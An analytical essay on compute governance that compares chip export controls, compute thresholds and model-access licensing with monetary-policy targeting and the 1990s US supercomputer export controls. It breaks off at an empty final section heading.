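# Can Governments Steer Frontier AI Capability Through Compute Thresholds, Chip Export Controls and Access Licensing?

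## Levers, intermediate quantities and goals

Compute governance is the use of computing power, or "compute", as a point of control over artificial intelligence. Governments turn to it because they cannot directly set an AI system's capability, such as how well it writes software or how much it knows about viruses. They can instead control which chips a developer can obtain, how much computation goes into training, and who may release or use the resulting model. How much these controls change capability depends on every step between the two.

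### From a licence to a model

A US rule of November 2026 illustrates the whole sequence from lever to intermediate quantity to goal. Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Many Chinese developers later began renting computing power in data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, had once advised that the rules did not cover companies selling computing capacity as a service, because they ship nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On 15 November, BIS (2026) released a rule meant to close that route.

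The rule took effect four days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Total processing performance (TPP) is the export rules' measure of a chip: its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Twelve million TPP is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If BIS refuses licences, Chinese customers have fewer chips to rent, and with fewer chips they have less room for large training runs. A person familiar with Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected its major releases to go from roughly six months apart to more than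 a year if it lost all overseas compute, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is what US agencies now write for AI.)

The licence requirement is the instrument, which the government sets directly. The compute Moonshot can use is an intermediate target, which the government influences but does not set. The goal concerns what Moonshot's models can do and, ultimately, national security, the purpose BIS gives in the text quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

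Part of the intended effect is lost at each step. Pass-through, the share of an intended change in one link that reaches the next, can be roughly estimated for the middle of this chain. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply of AI compute and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If the rule ended half of this remote access and nothing replaced it, China would lose about an eighth of its compute. A single developer could lose a much larger share. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than others on Nvidia chips overseas. Chinese chips may replace some of the lost compute. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has been training its next flagship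 model on Huawei chips, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

The evidence for the last link, from compute to models, is so far mainly forecasts. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology group Tencent, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late, Hindustan Times reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote access would greatly affect the large early training runs that flagship models need. Zhipu, a rival of Moonshot, was already behind schedule with its GLM-5.5 model on 26 November, but the rule was then one week old, and data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. American companies had also begun at about the same time to block distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger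 one, so it is hard to tell whether the rule or the blocking caused the delay.

### Compute and capability

Developers usually build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns general abilities from a very large body of data. In post-training, the developer refines it for particular tasks, generally with far less computation. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train the model, including those in post-training where a rule counts them. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored with a movable decimal point. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, in FLOP per second, to the car's speed. Legal thresholds for models apply to training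 compute, while chip controls apply to chip performance.

A short calculation explains why frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models of the day, needs thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, on an estimate that Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use. They give the H100 a peak speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second (hence 990 × 16, or 15,840 TPP) and assume that a training run achieves 30% of the peak. Then:

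training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

A training run of GPT-4's size would take one H100 more than 2,100 years. It would take 760 chips, the limit under the November rule, nearly three years, and 20,000 chips about 39 days. The chips must exchange results throughout the run, so developers generally put them in one place and connect them with very fast links. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the compute used to train notable models was growing four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite.

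Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time it runs. Training GPT-3 took about as much computation as a trillion single inferences, but when a model has hundreds of millions of users, its total inference compute can exceed its training compute. Developers can also often get better answers by using more inference compute on each one, so training compute alone does not determine a model's ability.

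Capability is harder to measure than the number of operations. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which models receive a score. A combined index merges many benchmarks into one number, so that it can compare models whose abilities are too far apart for any single test. Task length is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes at a set success rate, commonly 50%. Analysts also use these scores to calculate a capability lag, the time one group of models takes to match the best earlier score of another.

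### Three levers

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Most threshold laws let developers use as much compute as they like but impose duties such as reporting and testing above the threshold. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government and share safety test results when they used more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and colleagues want regulators to treat a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues describe a way to cap compute itself, using chips that could form fast links with only a small number of others, which would make a large training run physically harder. No such chips existed when they wrote.

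Chip export controls restrict supply. The government sorts chips by measured performance and requires sellers to get a licence before sending the faster ones to certain countries or users. It regulates sellers because it can punish them, while foreign developers are mostly out of its reach. However, chips have many uses, and controls on hardware restrict the harmless ones along with the worrying ones.

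Access licensing applies later, when the model exists or is about to. It makes government permission a condition for releasing the model or giving it to particular users, whether by law or through official pressure. Once a developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run the open-weight model, and a regulator has nothing left to withhold. The United States adopted a version of this lever in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule placed export controls on some model weights. Holland & Knight report that the government later announced it would not enforce that rule, and that the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

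### Four aims

People who argue about whether these levers "work" often have different aims in mind.

One goal is to see what developers are building. Before the 2023 order, according to Sastry and colleagues, the US government typically learned of an advanced model when its developer announced it publicly. Success would mean that officials know of every frontier training run before the model is released, and that no unreported frontier model appears. A threshold law could fully achieve this even if capability kept growing as fast as before.

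Slowing the whole frontier is a far more ambitious aim. Success would mean that the best score achieved by any developer anywhere rose more slowly than a credible estimate of its path without the measure. Heim and colleagues suggest one possible mechanism, in which governments buy up a large reserve of compute and use it to adjust how much the rest of the economy has. Export controls aimed at a single country are poorly suited to this aim because chips denied to a Chinese company may go to an American one, and the frontier may move just as fast or even faster.

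Holding one country back relative to another requires a different measure, the capability lag between them. Chinese developers had for some time been only around six months behind American ones, according to Hindustan Times, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months. The controls succeed if the lag is longer than it would have been without them. This is hard to establish because the lag also grows if the leader speeds up for unrelated reasons. A longer lag also does not mean weaker models, since both countries' systems can improve every month while the gap widens.

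The remaining aim is to decide who may use a finished model, which need not change the model's capability. This aim is met if people refused access go without the capability and people granted access can use it. Refusal fails if the excluded group steals the weights, finds an equally good open-weight model, or distils a copy. In September 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it had disrupted distillation efforts it attributed to several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu. VOA reported that Moonshot has denied that the gains of its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

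These aims can conflict. The November rule may well lengthen China's lag, but it does not obviously slow frontier development, and it could make Chinese development harder for Washington to see. According to The Straits Times, executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors that they expect Chinese developers to depend more on domestic chips, which no American company sells or tracks.

### The 2024 case for compute

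The fullest early argument for acting on compute came in February 2024 from Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from universities, research institutes and OpenAI. In their own summary, Heim and colleagues concede that readers may suspect a bias towards AI developers, and call the suspicion healthy. The first part of the argument is that compute matters. The amount used to train notable models had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and developers kept paying for more because more compute reliably produced better models. The second part is that governments can control compute, because it has four properties that no other ingredient of AI has in combination.

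Compute is detectable, since a large cluster fills a data centre and draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes. It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot have the same computing time, whereas a published algorithm spreads at almost no cost; the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. And its supply chain is concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Sastry and colleagues rated compute against the alternatives:

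| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the group's judgements, not measurements, and the group qualified some of them. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what runs inside, and an owner can hide one underground at some cost. The last column matters most for policy. In most industries, regulators wait until a product exists and then regulate its use, but copies of a model are easy to share and need little hardware to run. The group therefore concluded that rules on deployment would not be enough against the most serious risks, and that governments also need some control over development.

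They listed many weaknesses in compute controls. Specialised models can be dangerous even when trained with little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took less than 10^23 FLOP. Researchers with $200 and one graphics processor stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Buyers get around chip export controls by smuggling chips, renting computing power or using substitutes. Above all, algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or data, keeps lowering the compute that a given capability requires. Heim and colleagues answer that how much this progress weakens compute controls depends on whether a government cares about absolute or relative capability. Each year, more people can obtain a fixed capability, such as help with designing a pathogen. But the leading position stays expensive as long as more compute keeps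 producing better models, and only a few developers can pay for it.

Later critics have found this view complacent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and therefore considers fixed thresholds shortsighted. *Beyond Training* (2026) reads the recent literature as converging on the view that thresholds are useful for initial screening but insufficient alone, largely because they miss inference. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes the sharpest criticism, arguing that governments still treat compute as decisive because it suits their existing export controls, which rely on written thresholds and licensed shipments. This criticism has some merit, though ease of enforcement was openly half of the 2024 case. It matters only if compute, which officials find easy to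 count, no longer tracks the capability they care about.

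## What makes an intermediate target usable

Central banks faced the same problem decades ago. They wanted low inflation and steady output but could not set either, and in the 1970s many of them tried to reach those goals by steering the money supply, which they could not set either. Economists developed a theory of this approach. Their results about money apply to AI only by analogy, and the analogy holds better for some results than for others.

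A central bank's most direct tool is trading government bonds. It buys bonds with new reserves, the balances commercial banks keep with it, and withdraws reserves when it sells. This lets it fix either the quantity of reserves or a short-term interest rate, but not the money stock, which consists mainly of bank deposits. The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman pointed out in *The Value of Intermediate Targets in Implementing Monetary Policy* (1984) that more than forty thousand American institutions created those deposits, and that millions of people and businesses decided how much to hold.

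His later *Targets and Instruments of Monetary Policy* (1988) separates two questions this raises. The instrument problem is which price or quantity the central bank should fix directly. The intermediate-target problem is what role, if any, to give a quantity it can only influence. In AI policy, choosing between a licence requirement and a reporting duty is an instrument problem, while deciding whether to steer by compute at all is an intermediate-target problem.

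### Three conditions and two equations

Textbooks usually say that officials must be able to measure and control an intermediate target, and that it must move predictably with the goal. Measurement has to be quick as well as accurate, because the target is mainly useful for giving officials information before data on the goal arrive. In the 1970s Americans got new money stock figures every Thursday, according to Friedman's *The Inefficiency of Short-Run Monetary Targets for Monetary Policy* (1977), while figures for income and prices took longer. Richard Davis gives the other two conditions in his introduction to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Intermediate Targets and Indicators for Monetary Policy* (1990). The bank's economists examined many candidates, from the money stock to commodity prices and the exchange rate, and found serious limitations in every one.

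Two equations describe the chain:

X = cU + v

Y = bX + e

U is the setting of the instrument, X the intermediate target and Y the goal. The number c is how far the intermediate target moves for each unit of the instrument, and b is how far the goal moves for each unit of the intermediate target. Everything else that moves the intermediate target goes into v, and everything else that moves the goal goes into e. With the remote-access rule of November 2026, for example, a rise in Huawei's chip output would enter through v, and a better training method through e. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

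Y = bcU + bv + e

A policy's effect shrinks at each weak link. If half of an intended cut reaches the intermediate target and half of that change reaches the goal, the goal moves by a quarter of what officials intended. Unexpected changes in X also affect the goal, multiplied by b, while e affects it in full, however tightly officials control X. If b is 0.5 and v and e are independent, each with a variance of 1, the variance of the goal is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Perfect enforcement would remove v but reduce that variance only to 1.

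### Which quantity to hold steady

William Poole (1970), in *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Simple Stochastic Macro Model*, asked whether a central bank that wants steady income should fix the interest rate or the money stock and let the other vary. He calls both of them instruments because he assumes the bank can set either one exactly. Without random shocks the choice would not matter, since each interest rate would go with exactly one money stock, so Poole added shocks to spending and to the amount of money people want to hold.

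Suppose spending jumps. If the central bank fixes the interest rate, income rises by the full effect of the shock. If it fixes the money stock, people with higher incomes want more money for their transactions than is available, so the interest rate rises and limits the boom. Now suppose people simply want to hold more money. If the bank fixes the interest rate, it supplies the extra money and income does not change, whereas fixing the money stock lets the interest rate rise and causes an unnecessary slump.

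In a simple example, a one-unit rise in the interest rate lowers both income and the demand for money by one unit, and a one-unit rise in income raises the demand for money by one unit. Let S be the variance of spending shocks and D the variance of money-demand shocks, with the two kinds of shock independent of each other. The expected squared miss for income is S under a fixed interest rate and (S + D)/4 under a fixed money stock, so fixing the money stock is better when D is less than three times S. Poole also showed that a combination, in which the money supply responds to the interest rate by a set amount, does at least as well as either pure policy. In this example, when D is three times S, both pure policies give an expected squared miss of S, while the best combination gives 0.75 S.

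So neither instrument is better in general, and Poole notes that the better choice can change over time as the shocks change. A ceiling on compute resembles the fixed money stock. It would keep a surge of investment from raising capability, because the extra money could not buy extra training. It would not offset a better training method, which raises capability at any level of compute. Regulators face a related choice between taxing an activity and capping it.

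### How strong a dose

Poole treats the effect of policy as known and the shocks as random. William Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, asked what officials should do when they are unsure of the effect itself. Write k for the combined effect bc, and fold both shocks into one term, w, with a mean of zero:

Y = kU + w

Officials want Y to equal Y*. They do not know k, but they know that it has mean m and variance s², and that it is independent of w. The expected squared error is:

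(mU − Y*)² + s²U² + variance of w

The first term is the average miss. The second is uncertainty that the policy itself adds, and it grows with the square of the dose. The third does not depend on U, so ordinary shocks give no reason to do less. Setting the derivative with respect to U to zero gives m(mU − Y*) + s²U = 0, and therefore:

U = mY*/(m² + s²)

Officials who were certain of the effect would choose a setting of Y*/m. With m = 1 and s = 0.5, the best setting is 0.8 of that. With s = 1, where the uncertainty is as large as the average effect, the best setting is half of Y*/m. Uncertainties compound in a chain. If b and c are independent and each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, their product has a standard deviation of 0.75, and the best setting falls to 0.64 of Y*/m.

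Batini, Martin and Salmon (1999), in *Monetary policy and uncertainty*, obtain the same formula for a central bank that targets inflation. They also report Brian Sack's study of the United States, in which a rule that ignored uncertainty about the economy's responses would have moved interest rates more sharply than the Federal Reserve did. Allowing for that uncertainty made the recommended changes smaller.

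But this result assumes that a shortfall and an overshoot of the same size are equally bad. Under that assumption, if the effect is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, which gives the same mean and standard deviation as in the first example, the best setting is again 0.8 of the full dose. If a shortfall is ten times worse than an overshoot of the same size, the best setting rises to about 1.37. If the overshoot is ten times worse, it falls to about 0.68. People who fear that a dangerous capability will arrive too soon and people who fear that controls will push a rival into self-sufficiency could therefore want very different doses even if they agree on every estimate of the effect.

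*The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, finds that doubt about how long shocks will last can be another reason for stronger action. Brainard's model can't include this doubt because it covers only one period. According to Batini and colleagues, Thomas Sargent found that the rule with the least bad worst case could be more aggressive than the ordinary optimum. The case for a smaller first step also depends on being able to take another. A central bank that has done too little in March can do more in April, but a government can't recover a model's weights once it has let a developer publish them.

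### When the links themselves move

So far we have assumed that b and c are fixed numbers, or at least draws from a fixed distribution. Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique are separate reasons to doubt that assumption.

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. People find substitutes for whatever the officials count. *Monetary Targeting* (Argy, Brennan and Stevens, 1989) describes an example from France. The Banque de France set monthly ceilings on each bank's lending and punished banks that exceeded them. The banks kept controlled lending in line, but loans outside the ceilings grew, and these were the main reason when the money stock overshot its target. Davis, in the New York Fed's volume, is less sure that Goodhart's point is a serious problem for money and credit totals,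 but thinks it plainly could be one for market prices, since traders who know that officials act on a price will trade differently.

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) argues that forecasts of a new policy's effects can fail even when no one is targeting a statistic. Economists use past data to estimate how people respond to policy, but those people were acting on the policy they expected at the time, so a new policy changes their responses. Lucas's best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppliers produce more when prices are higher than they expected, because they partly mistake a general price rise for a rise in the price of their own goods. Past data will therefore show output rising with inflation. If the government raises inflation permanently, suppliers come to expect it and the extra output disappears, even though the equation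 fitted the past data well.

The two problems have different remedies. Officials can address Goodhart's problem by widening the definition of what they count or by watching several measures at once. Lucas concluded that officials can forecast how people will respond to rules those people know and understand, but not to improvised, unannounced decisions.

Both have plausible counterparts in compute. Goodhart's mechanism operates when a developer moves work from training, which a rule counts, to inference, which it does not, because this weakens the relation between counted compute and capability. The Lucas critique applies to export controls because a Chinese developer has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's chips if it expects American chips to become available again, but strong reason to do so if it expects a permanent ban. Its purchases before a permanent ban are therefore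 a poor guide to how much the ban will hurt it. This suggests that announcing a lasting control may itself lower c.

### How monetary targeting fared

Argy and colleagues collected the results for nine industrial countries. Between 1975 and 1987 these countries set 140 annual targets for money or credit and hit fewer than half. They overshot four times as often as they undershot. Most then based the next year's target on the actual outcome rather than the level they had missed, which left the excess in place.

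Canada is the most instructive case because its central bank could hit its target (a good c in the equations), but the target was not reliably linked to inflation (an unreliable b). The Bank of Canada chose M1, a narrow measure of cash and current-account deposits, and lowered the target range by about a percentage point in most years. From 1976 to 1980 it hit the range almost every time, and its one miss was a tenth of a point too low. Inflation still climbed back to about 10% between 1979 and 1982. In 1981 banks began to offer savings accounts that paid daily interest and allowed cheques, and customers moved their money out of M1. Taken at face value, the fall in M1 implied that the bank should loosen policy while inflation was high. The bank could not tell how much to adjust for the shift, and it dropped the target in 1982. By 1985, with no target, inflation was down to 3%.

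Italy targeted total credit and overshot in nearly every year, largely because government deficits kept exceeding forecasts. In Britain, the broad money measure exceeded its target in 1980 and 1981 while the economy weakened sharply and inflation fell. The Federal Reserve switched to closer control of bank reserves in October 1979 and let interest rates swing. Quarterly changes in a key short-term rate became three to four times as variable, yet the Fed hit its targets no more often. It dropped its M1 target in 1987. Japan's record appeared excellent, but the Bank of Japan forecast each year's money growth when three-quarters of the year had already passed.

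By the late 1980s Canada and Australia had abandoned targets for good, and the other seven countries had all changed the measure they targeted at least once. Argy and colleagues attributed most of these changes to a weakening relation between the chosen measure and income or prices, which came mainly from financial innovation and deregulation. This record is weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than is often claimed, because it shows that the relation changed but not that targeting changed it. Central banks also never treated the targets as binding. In the late 1970s, for example, the West German and Swiss banks let money grow far faster than planned to hold down their currencies. Inflation fell in most of the nine countries, but Argy and colleagues could not say how much of the fall was due to the targets.

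### Target or indicator

Friedman objected to the whole method in 1977, when it was still new. He argued that a central bank that steers by the money stock ignores everything else it knows about the economy and misuses the information in the money stock itself. If money grows faster than planned, people may be preparing to spend more, or they may only have moved savings into a different account. Strict targeting requires the same tightening in both cases. The right response is usually a fraction of the tightening needed to bring money back to its path, and the size of that fraction depends on how often such growth does signal higher spending. In 1984 Friedman tested how much several financial measures improved forecasts of income and prices. Most made a statistically detectable difference, but typically one too small to matter for policy, and he saw no compelling case for singling out any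 of them as the target.

Davis grants that the logic of this criticism "seems impeccable", but replies that it doesn't address the main case for targets. Output and inflation depend on many things besides the central bank, so the public can't fairly judge the bank by them alone, but it can judge whether the bank hit a number it announced in advance. People also learn from the target what the bank intends, and the bank can use it to check its day-to-day decisions.

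A compute threshold that only triggers further scrutiny, as Pistillo and colleagues want, uses compute as an indicator, much as Friedman recommends using money. A fixed cap would make compute a target in the strict sense, with the drawbacks Friedman describes. It would also have the advantage Davis describes, because outsiders could check whether a regulator had enforced a published FLOP limit far more easily than whether it had used good judgement about risk.

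### How far the analogy carries

Central banks had decades of data on money, income and prices, and still could not estimate b precisely. Governments trying to control AI have very little data. The American controls on chips for China date only from 2022, and the remote-access rule is newer. Brainard's formula requires officials to know m and s, but a regulator with a handful of observations, each made under a different rule, knows neither. Officials who guess the standard deviation can use the formula to justify intervening almost as strongly or as weakly as they like.

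The Federal Reserve also has more direct control over its instrument than BIS does. It creates the reserves it supplies and withdraws, can trade on any working day and sees the result quickly. BIS works through private exporters, who must identify their customers, and through data centres abroad. Because its remote-access rule includes a grace period, even a clear effect would take months to appear in available compute and longer to appear in models.

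The largest difference is in who resists the control. Banks and savers got around monetary controls because it was profitable, but no foreign government made it national policy to defeat Canada's M1 target. A rival state can subsidise domestic chips, tolerate smuggling and pay for the move to new software for as long as the control lasts. In the equations, these efforts deliberately lower c, unlike a random v or a one-off shift in behaviour.

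AI regulators do have some advantages over central banks. A central bank wants a particular rate of inflation and can miss in either direction, whereas a government may need only to delay a capability or keep it below some level, so it can tolerate less precise control. Compute also gives information months before any benchmark can, because developers must obtain chips and start a run well before there is a finished model to test. And if a government only wants to know which large training runs are under way, the intermediate target is nearly the same as the goal, so an unstable relation between compute and capability does much less harm.

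## What the supercomputer export controls of the 1990s showed

The United States has tried to control computing power before. Until the mid-1980s it controlled the sale of nearly every computer to communist countries. This became impractical once factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on models such as IBM's PC-XT. Officials then set a speed threshold to separate supercomputers from ordinary computers, and for two decades they had to keep raising it because ordinary computers kept reaching it.

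### The measure and the tiers

At first the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, coordinated controls on an unpublished list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they agreed on a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments. This limit was slightly above the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer. It rose to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994.

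The MTOPS formula took how fast each processor in a machine could carry out operations, adjusted that rate for the bit length of the operations and combined the results for all the processors. An official could calculate a machine's rating from its hardware specifications without running a program. But the rating was a theoretical peak, and two machines with the same rating could do very different amounts of useful work.

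In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives the original limits in its review *Export Controls* (1998) and the limits that followed in August 2000 in *Export Controls* (2000).

| Tier | Examples | Licence needed from January 1996 | Licence needed from August 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
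| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | Never | Never |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa and Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS | Above 45,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; from 2,000 for military or weapons-related buyers | Above 28,000 MTOPS |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya | Sales essentially banned | Sales essentially banned |

Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer in China or Russia was civilian. Commerce approved 395 licences in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, 77 high-performance computers went to China without an individual licence. Another 17 went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations in July 1998 and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. By then Congress had required exporters to notify Commerce before any sale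 above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, which gave officials ten days to object.

### A lower and an upper bound

The Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues was the main analysis behind the 1996 limits. They asked whether any limit could be defended. In their view, a control makes sense only if some important military tasks need a powerful computer, a hostile country could carry out those tasks if it had one, and the government can keep it from getting one. They turned these conditions into two numbers.

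The lower bound is the speed of the best computer that a hostile country can get regardless of the rules, either by building it or by acquiring an American one that nobody can keep track of. Computers are hard to track when they are small and cheap, when dealers rather than the manufacturer sell them, and when thousands are already in use. Easy upgrades make control even harder. For a few hundred thousand dollars or less, a buyer could get a basic Silicon Graphics Challenge, a multiprocessor computer, that was below the limit. The buyer could later add processor boards without the manufacturer's knowledge until the machine was well above it. Goodman and colleagues treated such models as uncontrollable about two years after they first shipped, when a second-hand market had formed.

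The upper bound comes from the military tasks. The researchers asked the people who ran each application for the smallest machine that would do the job usefully, and looked up its MTOPS rating. This minimum was often far below what the United States used. For example, engineers could design the F-22 fighter without a supercomputer, so banning supercomputer exports would not stop another country from doing the same calculations. The upper bound is the lowest of these minimums that lies above the lower bound. If the government set the limit higher than that, it would give up an application it could have protected, and if it set the limit below the lower bound, it would be trying to restrict machines it could no longer control.

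In mid-1995 the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A group of weapons research and design applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A limit could therefore be set between roughly 5,000 and 7,000. But the researchers expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 (GAO later reported this as 7,000) and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. By these figures, uncontrollable computers would soon be fast enough for the first group of applications and then for the second. A gap would remain only if new applications needed faster computers. The researchers expected some to appear, but suspected that most military applications would be possible on uncontrollable machines by 2000.

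The administration's 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 matched the study's upper bound. Its 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers was below the lower bound, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it.

### From 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

Between February 1994 and August 2000, the limit for countries like China rose from 1,500 to 28,000 MTOPS, doubling about every eighteen and a half months. Moore's law, as usually stated, has chip performance doubling every eighteen months. The two rates were close because by 2000 officials were setting the limit from manufacturers' forecasts. They expected a 6,100 MTOPS processor that autumn and an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS in early 2001, so they set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. By the early 2000s it was 190,000.

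Even these increases did not keep up with clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that work on one problem over a network. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues had largely left clusters out of their lower bound. The networks between workstations were then ten to a hundred times worse, in capacity and delay, than the links inside an integrated machine. Clusters were therefore good at jobs that split into independent pieces, such as analysing many images, but poor at weather prediction, where the processors must constantly exchange results.

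By May 1999, Commerce's technical advisers were reporting clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, built from readily available parts that could all be legally exported without a licence. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at an Indian research centre and concluded that controls on individual machines could not stop countries of concern from building something faster. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory added that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A weapons programme could probably supply the extra labour.

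The measure itself was also failing. MTOPS counted the short-number operations that makers of cheap chips had added for sound and video, which overstated the chips' scientific performance by up to a factor of two. It also did not distinguish ordinary processors from vector processors, which apply an operation to a whole row of numbers and are much better at some military calculations. In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only 64-bit floating-point operations and multiplies their peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which a vector machine reached at an unweighted rate of about 0.83 trillion and a machine with ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion.

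Officials used the new formula to set the limit where they thought they could still enforce it. They cited Chinese clusters already on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers as a reason to stop controlling lower-end systems, and kept controls on the expensive, special-order machines that only a few companies made. Applicants for computer export licences must still state performance by the 2006 measure, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

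### Two separate charges

GAO's criticisms of this policy fall into two groups that are easy to confuse. The first is that the government loosened the controls without studying what other countries would do with the computers. This is about b in the equations above, the effect of computing power on military capability. The second concerns whether the government could have enforced stricter controls, which is about c, its control over computing power.

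In 1998 GAO disputed the Stanford study's claim that the controls had become unenforceable, saying the study gave no evidence for it. For instance, the study had not calculated what tracking would cost, and said only that tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. GAO also looked for foreign suppliers and found hardly any. American subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, and Japan and Germany had similar export controls. China's own machines reached perhaps 2,500 MTOPS and relied on American technology.

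The reply came mainly from William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls. In testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), he said that the Stanford researchers had more data than they could publish, because companies had supplied it in confidence. He also said that GAO had probably given the right answer to the wrong question. He agreed that foreign manufacturers were no match for American ones, but said that American companies had sold thousands of machines of 1,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand more of up to 10,000, many of them in countries that did not control resale. He did not think the government could keep a well-funded weapons laboratory from secretly getting any machine much below 10,000 MTOPS.

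These sales figures show how many machines officials would have had to track, but not how many leaked. GAO asked government agencies for evidence that countries of concern had upgraded American computers beyond the limits, and the agencies provided none. Still, the Stanford group was closer to the truth about enforcement. Two years later GAO itself called the controls ineffective, although its main reason was the spread of clusters, which the 1995 study had given little weight.

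GAO's criticism that the security analysis was missing was stronger and did not change. The study was supposed to assess how countries of concern could use the computers, but it discussed only American uses. Its principal author told GAO that the government did not collect the necessary data. In a 1998 follow-up, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer said that they had received few answers to their requests to the security agencies. The Defense Department insisted that it had considered the risks, but gave GAO no documents to show this. The president's August 2000 justification to Congress covered 22 military applications, while the follow-up study had listed 172 that ran on machines within the new limit. IT World Canada reported that GAO also called a later increase in the limit "analytically weak".

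Reinsch acknowledged that the administration had first asked what it could control and only then considered national security. He saw little point in starting with national security, because people could design a nuclear weapon on an office PC and nobody could stop the sale of PCs. This is a good reason not to pretend that PCs can be controlled, but a weak reason to skip the security analysis. When the Energy Department finally studied nuclear uses in 1998, it found that the benefit of faster computers varied widely between countries. China stood to gain the most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, while faster computers would help Russia less because it already had so much test data. A government that knows which countries would benefit most can choose where to focus enforcement and prepare countermeasures where enforcement is hopeless.

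### How AI chips compare

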